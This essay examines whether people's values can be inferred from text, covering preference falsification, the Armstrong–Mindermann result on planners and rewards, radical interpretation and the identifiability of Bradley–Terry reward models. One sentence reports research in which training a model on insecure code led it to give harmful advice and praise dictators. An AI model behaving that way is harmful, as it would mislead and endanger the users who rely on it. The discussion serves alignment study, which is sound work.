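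More text does not remove the uncertainty if two kinds of people write alike in every situation the corpus covers. Suppose people who value power most and people who value achievement most write the same things, while every other group is easy to recognise. However much they write, a reader can only guess between those two groups with even odds. If the two groups make up a fifth of writers, the reader is right at most 90 per cent of the time overall. Yet the remaining uncertainty averages only 0.2 bits, a level at which Fano's inequality would allow 98 per cent accuracy. Average uncertainty can therefore be low even when a reader cannot tell which of two values some people put first.

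Texts written in new situations might distinguish the two groups. For example, someone who has to choose between a prestigious prize and a seat on the board may explain the choice in a letter to a friend.

### Can text supply the missing context?

Before Cheng and Cotterell's bound, Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable carrying messages between two people. It can learn which messages tend to follow which, but it never observes the world they are writing about.

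An obvious reply is that some text shows what other text means. For example, a programmer may write a line that sets x to 3 and then a check that x equals 3, which reveals something about what the first line does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much such clues can reveal. They imagined a learner who can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, the learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order and find the first that equals a given expression. Two expressions have the same value exactly when their searches end at the same string, so the learner can group expressions by value with a finite number of questions for each.

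The method can fail when the value of an expression depends on context. Merrill and colleagues describe programs that test whether a number *n* is below a secret limit, which may be infinite. A learner who has found that every number up to 1,000 is below the limit cannot tell whether the limit is 1,001 or infinite, and the same problem remains however many more numbers the learner tries. So no algorithm can work out, from a finite number of questions, whether the test means the same thing as the word "True". The result would hold even if the answers revealed what speakers intended.

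The limit is still identifiable, because the complete list of answers would determine it, but a learner may never be able to stop asking. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code, but they prove nothing about it. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested language models of the time and found that they reproduced meaning much less well when an expression's value could change with context.

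Others reject the idea that a corpus is form without meaning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that people who understood the language produced the text, so its expressions already have meanings. This is a good reason to expect text to contain information about meaning, and probably about values too. But Cheng and Cotterell's bound already allows for such information, which may not be enough to settle what a particular person meant or valued.

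Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives evidence that text can reveal a lot. Models of different languages arrange their words in similar geometric patterns, and researchers have used these patterns to build bilingual dictionaries without example translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words within one language.

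Matching patterns in this way requires some asymmetry. If Schwartz's ten values were evenly spaced around their circle, two such circles would fit together in 20 ways, ten by rotation and ten more by flipping one circle over and rotating it. Real languages are less regular, so a dictionary may well get "tradition" right. Even then, the dictionary would show what people mean by "tradition" but not how much any of them cares about it.

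In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell gave a similar reply about preferences. Novels show the choices characters make and sometimes their motives, so Russell thinks a machine could use books to form a general idea of what people want. It could then refine this idea for each person it deals with, for example if someone turns out to be vegan.

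Russell's reply is persuasive because much of the context missing from one text may be in another. A diary might explain a letter, and a property register might show where the letter's writer lives. Cheng and Cotterell accept that extra context can help and suggest calculating the limits that would apply with it included. But a general idea of what people want is only a starting point for judging individuals. In the letter example, it would give the 90 to 10 split, but placing a writer in one group or the other would require information specific to that writer. The general idea could also be wrong, because it depends on who writes and what they are willing to write.

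### Who writes, and how often

Even if every document showed without error whether its author holds a certain value, the corpus could still misrepresent how many people hold it. In the table, everyone in the first population writes equally often, while in the second, people who hold the value write two sevenths as often as everyone else.

| Per 1,000 people | First population | Second population |
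|---|---|---|
| People who hold the value | 300 | 600 |
| Documents by each of them | 7 | 2 |
| Documents by each other person | 7 | 7 |
| Documents by people who hold the value | 2,100 | 1,200 |
| Documents by everyone else | 4,900 | 2,800 |
| Share of documents by people who hold the value | 30% | 30% |

A minority of one population and a majority of another could hold the same value, yet in both, a random document could have a 30 per cent chance of coming from someone who holds it. Sampling more documents would make the 30 per cent estimate more precise, but would not distinguish the two populations. Knowing that people write an average of 7 documents in the first population and 4 in the second would not be enough either, because a population with the same minority as the first, in which everyone wrote 4 documents, would look the same as the second.

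Author names would help in this example, because we could count people instead of documents and find 300 who hold the value in one population and 600 in the other. They would not help if the populations differed in who writes at all. If two sevenths of the people who hold the value write 7 documents each and the rest write nothing, people who hold the value make up 30 per cent of both authors and documents, and counting authors misses those who write nothing.

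Outside knowledge about writing habits can narrow the range. If *h* is the share of people who hold the value and *r* is their rate of writing relative to everyone else's, their share of the documents is *hr*/(*hr* + 1 − *h*). With *r* unrestricted, a share of 30 per cent is compatible with any *h* between 0 and 1. If we knew *r* lay between one half and 2, *h* would lie between 18 and 46 per cent. This is partial identification, and the narrowing comes entirely from the assumption about *r*, because the documents contain no information about it.

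### What goes without saying

Writers may also leave out the values that matter most to them. In Cheng and Cotterell's account, speakers leave unsaid what the context already makes clear, and a value that everyone in a community shares is part of the context. A monk writing to another monk has little reason to mention that he respects tradition, though a visitor to the monastery might write at length about the monks' respect for it.

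Counting how often people mention a value could give a misleading estimate of how many hold it. In a simple model, people mention a value only when they hold it and are writing to someone who does not. If a share *s* of the community holds the value, and people write to one another at random, the share of letters that mention it is *s*(1 − *s*). This is 16 per cent when a fifth of the community holds the value and also when four fifths do. As the value spreads from half the community to everyone, the share of letters that mention it falls from 25 per cent to zero.

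Real writers do mention shared values, for instance in sermons and wedding speeches, so the relation is probably not this simple. But the model contradicts the assumption behind Chen and Ye's dictionary method, that people are more likely to express what matters more to them. An analyst would need to know how much silence about a value comes from agreement and how much from indifference.

### Preference falsification

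Fear and politeness can also make people write things they don't believe. The economist Timur Kuran defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference," as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. A private preference is the one a person would express without social pressure. The Hindu describes a milder form, in which people keep their real views to themselves, and notes that the problem is more common among people whose views go against the mainstream.

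Psychologists use a broader term, social desirability, for the tendency to present oneself in a favourable light, whether or not there is any threat. Someone who overstates how much they care about kindness may only want to be liked, but this has the same effect on a corpus.

Unlike silence, falsification adds misleading text. Suppose everyone writes equally often, and 30 per cent of people express a value. Perhaps 30 per cent hold it and everyone is honest, or 60 per cent hold it and half of them pretend not to. If the pretenders write just like people who don't hold the value, the two cases produce the same corpus.

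Kuran observes that to fake a preference successfully, people must also hide the knowledge on which their real preference rests. He calls this knowledge falsification. Someone who privately opposes a policy but writes in support of it might otherwise describe its effects in a way that a real supporter would not. If the writer also misstated beliefs to match the false preference, the reasoning would look consistent, and a careful reader might not detect the pretence.

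Sudden changes in what people express show how hard it is to interpret such evidence. *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a New Republic review of Kuran's 1995 book, quotes a Hungarian who remarked, a year after the revolution, that the Communists had run the country a year earlier and now nobody could find one. People may have hidden their opposition before the revolution, hidden their loyalty after it, or changed their minds. All three would produce pro-Communist writing before the revolution and very little afterwards.

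Comparing what people write under different degrees of pressure gives better evidence of what they value. If the same people praise the authorities in signed letters and mock them in anonymous ones, at least some of the praise was probably insincere. The comparison is weaker when we cannot tell whether the same people wrote both, because people with something to hide may be more likely to write anonymously.

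Researchers can also use a list experiment, which lets people admit to a view without anyone knowing. Half the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, provided that participants report the total honestly and the extra statement does not change their answers to the others. In the example above, this would show that half the people who hold the value conceal it in their writing. It would not show which people, because a participant who reports agreeing with three statements could have any three in mind.

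## Can values be told apart from beliefs and mistakes?

People who conceal a value deliberately write things that conflict with it. Many others do so unintentionally, because they are careless, biased or misinformed, or because they write what everyone around them writes. We can therefore infer someone's values from their text only if we know how those values affect what they write.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a strong version of this for behaviour in general. They call the rule that leads from values to behaviour a planner. It covers everything between what people want and what they do, including skill, bias and forgetfulness.

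### Every reward fits some planner

In their model, a policy π lists what a person does in every possible situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (*p*, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if *p*(R) = π. For writing, a situation can be the circumstances and the text so far, and an action can be the next word. The policy then covers everything the person would write in any circumstances, which is far more than any corpus contains.

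Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy. They show, with a proof they call trivial, that behaviour alone still doesn't rule out any reward function, because every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the same policy.

Suppose a columnist regularly praises honesty. The table gives five explanations that all predict exactly the same writing. Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate.

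| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the columnist |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary writer's, with some skill and some biases | High when honesty prospers | Values honesty and writes in its favour |
| Produces these columns whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Values nothing and writes by convention |
| Always picks the word with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each word the columnist writes, 0 for any other | Wants to write exactly these words and never makes a mistake |
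| Always picks the word with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each word the columnist writes, 0 for any other | Dislikes every word and always makes the worst choice |
| The reverse of the ordinary writer's | Low when honesty prospers | Values dishonesty and systematically writes against it |

A reversed planner acts on any reward as the original would act on the opposite reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward therefore leaves all observable behavior unchanged.

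Plenty of people praise honesty because readers expect it, so a columnist could realistically be doing the same. It is hard to take seriously the explanation that the columnist values dishonesty and keeps promoting honesty by mistake, but no column is evidence against it.

The problem remains even if we know almost everything about the planner. Many AI researchers assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually, but not always, choose what they value more. If praising honesty is worth *d* more to the columnist than keeping quiet about it, the probability of praise is

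1 / (1 + exp(−β*d*)),

where β measures how reliably the columnist acts on the difference. With *d* = 2 and β = 1, the columnist praises honesty 88 per cent of the time. The same is true with *d* = 0.5 and β = 4, or with *d* = −2 and β = −1. Assuming that β is positive settles whether the columnist favours honesty, but not how strongly.

This ignorance could lead anyone who acts on the columnist's behalf to choose badly. Regret is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy followed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever an AI system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose an assistant must send either a frank letter or a tactful one, and doesn't know which is worth 1 to the columnist and which is worth −1. If it sends the frank letter, its regret could be 2, the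 maximum. Tossing a coin limits its expected regret to 1, and no strategy guarantees less.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so an assistant with good reason to think the columnist prefers frankness could ignore it. But that reason can't come from behaviour alone.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and reward.

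Suppose the shortest program that describes everything the columnist would write is a million bits long. Given any compatible pair, a short extra program, perhaps 100 bits, can apply the planner to the reward and recover the writing, so every compatible pair must be at least about 999,900 bits long. Turning a description of the writing into a degenerate pair takes perhaps 200 more bits, for instance to add an instruction to ignore the reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most about 300 bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

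These lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "*c*-reasonable" ones, in which turning a compatible pair into a degenerate or reversed one adds at most *c* bits. How small *c* must be is a matter of judgement, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. The assumption seems mild for ordinary languages, where a short loop can find the action with the highest reward and a minus sign can reverse a reward.

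An explanation can be nearly as simple as another and still be much less probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so 10 extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. Suppose the shortest description of the columnist's writing consists of the columnist's values and an account of how the columnist thinks. A degenerate pair would then have to include all of that plus an instruction to repackage it, so the simplicity prior might strongly favour the true pair.

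Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely, because they conjecture that any pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They give several arguments but no proof:

- A reasonable pair has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The pair would have to say how large this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
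- People disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about a choice after hearing an argument.
- Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences, and nobody has found one.

I find the disagreement about rationality more convincing than the detail of the biases. The effects of a bias are already part of a person's behaviour, so any combination of values and decision-making that fits the behaviour has to account for them. Choosing whose standard of rationality to use adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

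The argument about the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture. Seeking something and avoiding it are about equally easy to program, so the true pair and its reverse have similar lengths, and the theorem does not establish which is shorter. If the simplicity prior favoured one of them, it could be because of a quirk of the programming language.

Other measures of simplicity do not help much. If we count running time as well as length, the planner that ignores the reward still does well, because it takes no longer to run than the behaviour it reproduces. If we require only the reward to be simple, no reward is simpler than zero, and if we require only the planner to be simple, few planners are simpler than one that always picks the highest reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but a new pair could still meet this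 requirement by using one of them for half of all situations and another for the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational that do not come from observing behaviour. Suppose 99 per cent of columnists write in line with their values and 1 per cent write against them, and we start out thinking a particular columnist is equally likely to value honesty or dishonesty. After one column in praise of honesty, the odds are 99 to 1 that the columnist values it. A thousand such columns would leave the odds unchanged, because a columnist who values dishonesty and writes against their values would produce the same columns. It is reasonable to conclude that the columnist values honesty if the 99 per cent assumption is reasonable, but the columns do not test that assumption.

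An incorrect assumption about the planner can also produce a confident error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from the ambiguity about rewards that remains even when the planner is known. Most methods for inferring rewards assume that people are risk-neutral and discount the future at a constant rate, although psychologists have plenty of evidence against both assumptions. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which an incorrect model of behaviour led to large errors about the reward, but these shrank as the model improved. An approximate planner may therefore be good enough for some purposes. They do not expect anyone to find a completely accurate one, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

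### Strong concern or strong expectation

Even if people are perfectly rational, we can confuse what they want with what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. Her call would be rational if she wanted the money and, judging by the cards, expected to win. It would also be rational if she were attracted to Bob, wanted to flatter him by losing, and took his confidence as a sign that she would lose.

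The same confusion affects how much someone seems to care. Suppose a resident is considering three letters to the council about the road through the wetland: one opposing it, one asking for a study and one supporting it. The table gives two accounts of the resident.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the road would harm the wetland | 20% | 80% |
| Value of opposing, asking for a study and supporting, if the road is harmful | 40, 20, 0 | 10, 5, 0 |
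| Value of the same three letters, if the road is harmless | 0, 4, 5 | 0, 16, 20 |
| Expected value of the three letters | 8, 7.2, 4 | 8, 7.2, 4 |

In the first account, the resident thinks harm is unlikely but cares so much about the wetland that supporting a harmful road would be eight times as bad as opposing a harmless one. In the second, the resident expects harm but cares more about getting the road, so supporting a harmful road would be only half as bad as opposing a harmless one. Both accounts predict that the resident will oppose the road, and their predictions also match for every other letter the resident could write.

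Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general rule. Let μ(*s*) be the probability of a state of the world *s*, and let u(*s*) be the utility of some outcome in that state. We can replace μ with any other probabilities μ′ that are never zero, as long as we also replace the utilities with

u′(*s*) = u(*s*) × μ(*s*) / μ′(*s*).

Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, and none of these products changes. In the table, the probability of harm becomes four times as large, so the utilities of harm become a quarter as large.

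Utility is state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world is true. This makes it hard to separate people's beliefs from their utilities by looking at their choices. The usual way to avoid the problem is to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. Tsakas notes that this assumption picks one of infinitely many pairs of beliefs and utilities that fit the same choices. He also notes that Leonard Savage, who founded this approach in the 1950s, conceded in a letter that the problem was serious.

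Tsakas illustrates this with a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If it is worth six times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a 60 per cent chance.

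*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a more extreme case. A political expert expects a certain candidate to win but thinks the victory would be such a disaster that money would no longer matter. Anyone who inferred the expert's forecast from their bets on the election would be misled.

Tsakas proposes to solve the problem by asking about something else. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which he got. Bets that pay only if he recovers, and others that pay only if he does not, can therefore reveal what she believes about the drug in each case. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. Her overall probability of recovery, *x*, must then satisfy

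0.6*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.5,

so *x* is 75 per cent. By Bayes' rule, she gives him a 60 per cent chance on the placebo, which is also the chance she would give him without the trial. We learn this without knowing how much money is worth to her in either state, but we have to assume that she has no other reason to care which treatment he got.

A corpus is unlikely to contain bets like these, but it has an advantage over betting records because writers often state their beliefs. They also discuss imaginary cases. Baccelli argues that a complete solution needs preferences that go beyond actual choices, such as hypothetical ones. If the resident writes, "I would oppose this road even if there were only a small chance of harm," this favours the first account, but only if the resident is sincere and uses "harm" as we do.

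### Radical interpretation

Philosophers have studied what happens if we cannot take the meaning of words for granted. In Willard Van Orman Quine's best-known example, a translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". The speaker would agree to it on the same occasions either way, since wherever there is a rabbit, there are also its parts.

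Donald Davidson, Quine's student, pointed out that belief and meaning depend on each other. If someone calls emeralds blue, the speaker may use "blue" to mean green, or may use the word as we do and be wrong about emeralds. According to Davidson, an interpreter can consistently adopt either reading. Words for values could be ambiguous in the same way. If our columnist calls insults "honest", the columnist either uses the word for any blunt remark or thinks that insults express the truth.

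Interpreters usually escape the circle by applying a principle of charity. Quine used it to avoid translations that make speakers say silly things. Davidson used it to make speakers intelligible, which generally means attributing to them beliefs much like our own. Once the interpreter has assumed what a speaker believes, the interpreter can work out what the speaker's words mean.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) extended the problem to desires by asking how all the physical facts about a man named Karl could determine what Karl believes, wants and means. His answer relies on six principles, two of which matter most for values. Under the Principle of Charity, we attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which in practice means those we would have in his place. Under the Rationalization Principle, we attribute beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what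 he does.

These principles leave little doubt about which explanation of the columnist to choose. Rationalization excludes both the planner that always makes the worst choice and the one that ignores the reward. Charity favours a love of honesty over a love of dishonesty, because most of us think people ought to value honesty. The two principles therefore act as normative assumptions. They select one of the explanations that fit the columns, but we could not have learned from any column that they were the right principles to use.

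Another of Lewis's six principles, the Manifestation Principle, is that people's beliefs normally show in what they are disposed to say. Lewis thought there should be a matching principle for desires but did not see how to state it. Anyone who infers values from text needs that principle for desires.

Charity also depends on who is interpreting. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, observe that three charitable interpreters with different beliefs and desires will interpret the same person differently. A reader who loves wildlife may conclude that whoever wrote the wetland letter does too, while a reader with a house near the road may suspect that the writer is worried about house prices. Lewis partly anticipated this by suggesting that Karl's desires should follow from his own beliefs and the basic values he shares with us, and he allowed that Karl's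 training might have changed those values. This makes it easier to understand someone with different beliefs, but charity still makes us less likely to recognise when someone's basic values differ from ours.

Lewis and Davidson both hoped to reduce the role of judgement by using a theorem about Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which derives probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that preferences in Jeffrey's theory generally determine only the product of probability and utility. Suppose Karla wants a successful career and thinks snow is more likely in Copenhagen than in London. Her preferences can also fit a probability function on which career success with snow in London is more likely than career success with snow in Copenhagen. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find that decision theories that avoid this problem either set conditions that ordinary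 people do not meet or need information about a person's mind that an interpreter could not get from the physical facts.

These philosophers disagree about what the ambiguity means. For Quine, there is no fact about which translation is correct. If that is also true of values, there is nothing to identify. Davidson compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature differently. The comparison does not fit the columnist, because valuing honesty and valuing dishonesty are not two ways of describing the same thing. Lewis held that if two interpretations satisfied every known constraint perfectly, this would only prove that we had not yet found all the constraints. He acknowledged that this is a statement of faith, and it does not tell us what the missing constraint is.

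### Can we get the assumptions from people?

Stuart Russell has questioned whether Armstrong and Mindermann's result matters in practice. In 1997 Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake.

Armstrong agreed that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose, but replied that he had tried to lose to his own young daughter and sometimes failed because she missed the moves he had left open. We know Kasparov wanted to win because he was the world champion and was playing in public for a large prize. If he had been playing his daughter for Monopoly money, the same moves would be weaker evidence that he wanted to win. Real money and Monopoly money are both coloured paper, and nothing in the paper shows which kind people want.

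Russell's example shows that some explanations are too implausible to worry about, but that judgement relies on what we already know about people, not on the behaviour alone. This knowledge works well for a chess champion but helps less with the columnist, because sincere and conventional praise are both common.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. A complete physical simulation of a computer would not need to mention files, so one could argue that no observation of its circuits determines which files it contains. Yet computers obviously have files. The comparison suggests that values, like files, are a useful approximate description of a complicated system, and that we should not expect to find them until we define them. We can define files as what appears when someone opens a file viewer. Values need a similar definition, and choosing one is already a normative assumption.

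Armstrong later suggested that language models could supply the assumptions, because they absorb them from what people write about each other's motives. As an early test, he asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, about Kasparov's intentions. According to its output, Kasparov wanted to win the match against the computer, but in a game with his daughter he probably cared more about encouraging her.

This is a real solution to one part of the problem. If people broadly agree about how to infer motives, a model that has learned their method can apply it to a new text. But the theorem still holds, because the model has added the assumptions it needed. Armstrong gave two warnings, which apply to today's much stronger models as well:

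- A model may use words like "human flourishing" correctly in text without connecting them to the same things in the world as we do.
- People have not agreed on what "human" or "flourishing" would mean in every future situation, so a model would have to extend these ideas to cases that no text has settled.

Using text to interpret text also has limits. Statements about motives are themselves behaviour, and people may follow convention when they write about others, as they do when they write about themselves. If most commentators describe columnists who praise honesty as sincere, the model will probably do so too, whether or not the columnists are sincere.

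One could instead have the model predict what people with various values would write, then compare its predictions with the actual text. This does not rely on explicit statements about motives, which are rare and often inaccurate. But the model then serves as the planner, so any mistake it makes about how people with a given value write becomes a mistake about the values.

### Looking inside the person

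Armstrong also proposed looking for "proto-preferences", the judgements people make when they imagine a situation and think one outcome better than another. To find out what Alice wants, we could examine how she reaches her decision. She wants the money if she works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, but she wants Bob if she works it out from his behaviour and calls when it is low. The theorem does not rule out this approach because it concerns only behaviour, and two programs can produce the same move in different ways.

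In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic objected that proto-preferences are no easier to identify than preferences. Someone still has to decide which parts of a brain count as its models of the world and which count as its judgements of better and worse. If I imagine what you want, my brain contains a representation of your judgement, which an observer must not mistake for mine. The observer also has to decide whether a reflex expresses a value. Armstrong replied that neuroscience could help answer such questions. The critic doubted that it would do so soon, but was more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values.

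Armstrong is right that facts about the brain could rule out explanations that behaviour cannot, but the critic is also right that no recording comes with labels. Even Alice's program is informative only if a variable called "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The proposal offers little direct help with a corpus, because a finished column does not show how the columnist arrived at it.

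### Are simple values easier to identify?

A more hopeful argument is that human values may have few dimensions, which would make them easier to learn. According to a formula that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, the number of demonstrations a machine needs to learn a task from an expert grows roughly in proportion to *k* log *k*, where *k* is the number of features that matter. By one calculation based on this formula, learning complex values would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, while learning values with few dimensions would take about 200 times fewer.

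Some evidence that values have few dimensions comes from AI models. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful advice and praise dictators, and that one or a few directions inside the model often control this change. But such a direction may only show where the model places something on a scale of good and bad that it has already learned. Similarly, a model may have a single direction for elephants, but a position along it would not explain what an elephant is to someone who didn't already know.

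Even if values have few dimensions, this reduces only the amount of data we need. Abbeel and Ng's formula guarantees that the machine will perform nearly as well as the expert, not that it will recover what the expert wants. Suppose the columnist's values consist of a single number *w*, positive if they value honesty and negative if they value dishonesty. An ordinary planner with *w* = 0.8 and its reverse with *w* = −0.8 produce the same columns. If we assume an ordinary planner, a few columns may be enough to show that *w* is positive. Without some assumption about the planner, we could read everything the columnist ever writes and still not know the sign of *w*.

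## Do comparisons between texts pin down what a person prefers?

Corpora contain many comparisons. Readers vote for one comment over another, juries rank essays, and people write that they would rather have a quiet street than a new shop. AI developers also pay people to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and then train a reward model to predict the choices. Comparisons are promising evidence about trade-offs because the person choosing has to give something up. But an analyst needs a planner to infer rewards from choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model.

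### Differences without a zero or a unit

The Bradley–Terry model gives each text a reward r, and assumes that a person prefers text A to text B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two texts have the same reward, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If one text's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73 per cent, and differences of 2 and 3 give 88 and 95 per cent. The difference can also be calculated from the person's choices, because it equals the logarithm of the odds. If someone prefers a frank letter to a tactful one 73 per cent of the time, the frank letter's reward is higher by 1, but the two rewards could be 3 and 2, 103 and 102, or −4 and −5. Comparing more letters does not show whether the person thinks they are all excellent or all terrible, because every choice depends only on a difference.

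Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the shift in rewards can be different for every prompt. Suppose a judge gives two letters about a road rewards of 3 and 2, and two letters about a school rewards of 1 and 0. Adding 10 to the rewards of both school letters does not change the judge's choices between letters on the same topic, but the judge would now prefer either school letter to either road letter. A few comparisons between road letters and school letters would reveal this change, which comparisons within a topic cannot detect.

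Choices between texts also cannot separate how much more a person values one text than another from β, the reliability with which the person acts on that difference. If someone chooses one text 73 per cent of the time, the difference could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that scaling the rewards has the same effect as changing the noise, as long as the choices are not fully predictable.

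Ratios of differences do not have this problem. If the judge also prefers the tactful letter to a sarcastic one 88 per cent of the time, the second gap is twice the first for any value of β, as long as β is the same in both comparisons. A judge who finds sarcasm easier to assess than tact would have a higher β in the second comparison, and the inferred ratio would be wrong.

The model also makes a testable prediction. The log odds add up, so the judge should prefer the frank letter to the sarcastic one 95 per cent of the time. The model cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73 per cent of the time, the log odds of each preference are 1, but under the model the three must add up to 0. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) warns that methods that rely too heavily on the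 model can give biased or unstable results in such cases. Circles could easily arise if people judge each pair by whichever value it brings to mind.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out, for many kinds of data, exactly which changes to a reward function would go undetected even with unlimited data. In their setting, a person or machine takes a series of steps and earns a reward for each, with later rewards counting somewhat less. For text, each step could be a sentence and the whole series could be a letter.

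| Evidence | Changes to the rewards that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments, with β known | Rewards for steps that can never happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences, with β known | Moving reward between earlier and later steps; adding a constant to every total; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Choices between gambles over complete sequences | All of these, and multiplying every reward by a positive number |
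| Error-free comparisons of complete sequences | At least the same changes as for gambles |
| Error-free comparisons of any fragments | At least multiplying by a positive number; in some tasks, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Behaviour with Bradley–Terry-like errors | Moving reward between steps; moving it between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average |
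| Perfectly optimal behaviour | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

If we ignore the discount on later rewards, we can move reward between steps without changing the total for any complete letter. Suppose a reader gets 1 from a polite opening and 2 from the argument after it. We can raise the reward of the opening to 3 and lower the reward of whatever follows it by 2. Comparisons of complete letters still show that politeness helps, but not whether the reader enjoys it for its own sake or because it makes the rest more welcome. Asking about openings alone would show this.

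The first row is compatible with the point about rewards of 3 and 2 because Skalse and colleagues let people compare a fragment with an empty one, whose total is zero by definition. If the tactful letter is worth 2 to someone, they would choose it over nothing 88 per cent of the time. If it is worth 102, they would almost always choose it. People who judge text are rarely given the option of choosing nothing.

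Comparisons between stretches of equal length don't determine the zero point of a person's reward scale, and this can matter a great deal. In one task that Knox and colleagues describe, every step before the goal has a reward of -1. If the reward were +1 instead, choices between stretches of equal length would have the same probabilities, because both totals would rise by the same amount. But the best plan would change from finishing quickly to never finishing. For a writer, the same change would mean writing forever instead of stopping as soon as possible.

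Under the Bradley–Terry model, noisy comparisons reveal more about a person's preferences than error-free ones, because people make fewer errors when the gap in value between two options is larger. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss worth −10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the person should take it, but if the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and they should not. Someone who never makes mistakes ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss in both cases, so error-free rankings of the outcomes cannot show whether to gamble.

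Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends entirely on the form of the errors. If a judge picks the wrong text one time in ten, however large the gap in preference between the two texts, the choices reveal how the judge ranks the texts but not how strongly the judge prefers one to another.

An ambiguity about a person's rewards can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Suppose a letter to the council has a 50 per cent chance of persuading it and otherwise offends it. One writer assigns a reward of 10 to persuading and −6 to offending, while another assigns 2 to each. The letter is worth 2 on average to both writers, so they send it equally often. If a friendlier council takes office and the chance of persuading rises to 90 per cent, the letter is worth 8.4 to the first writer and still 2 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when data have this ambiguity,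 the learned rewards can imply anything about actions whose consequences have changed.

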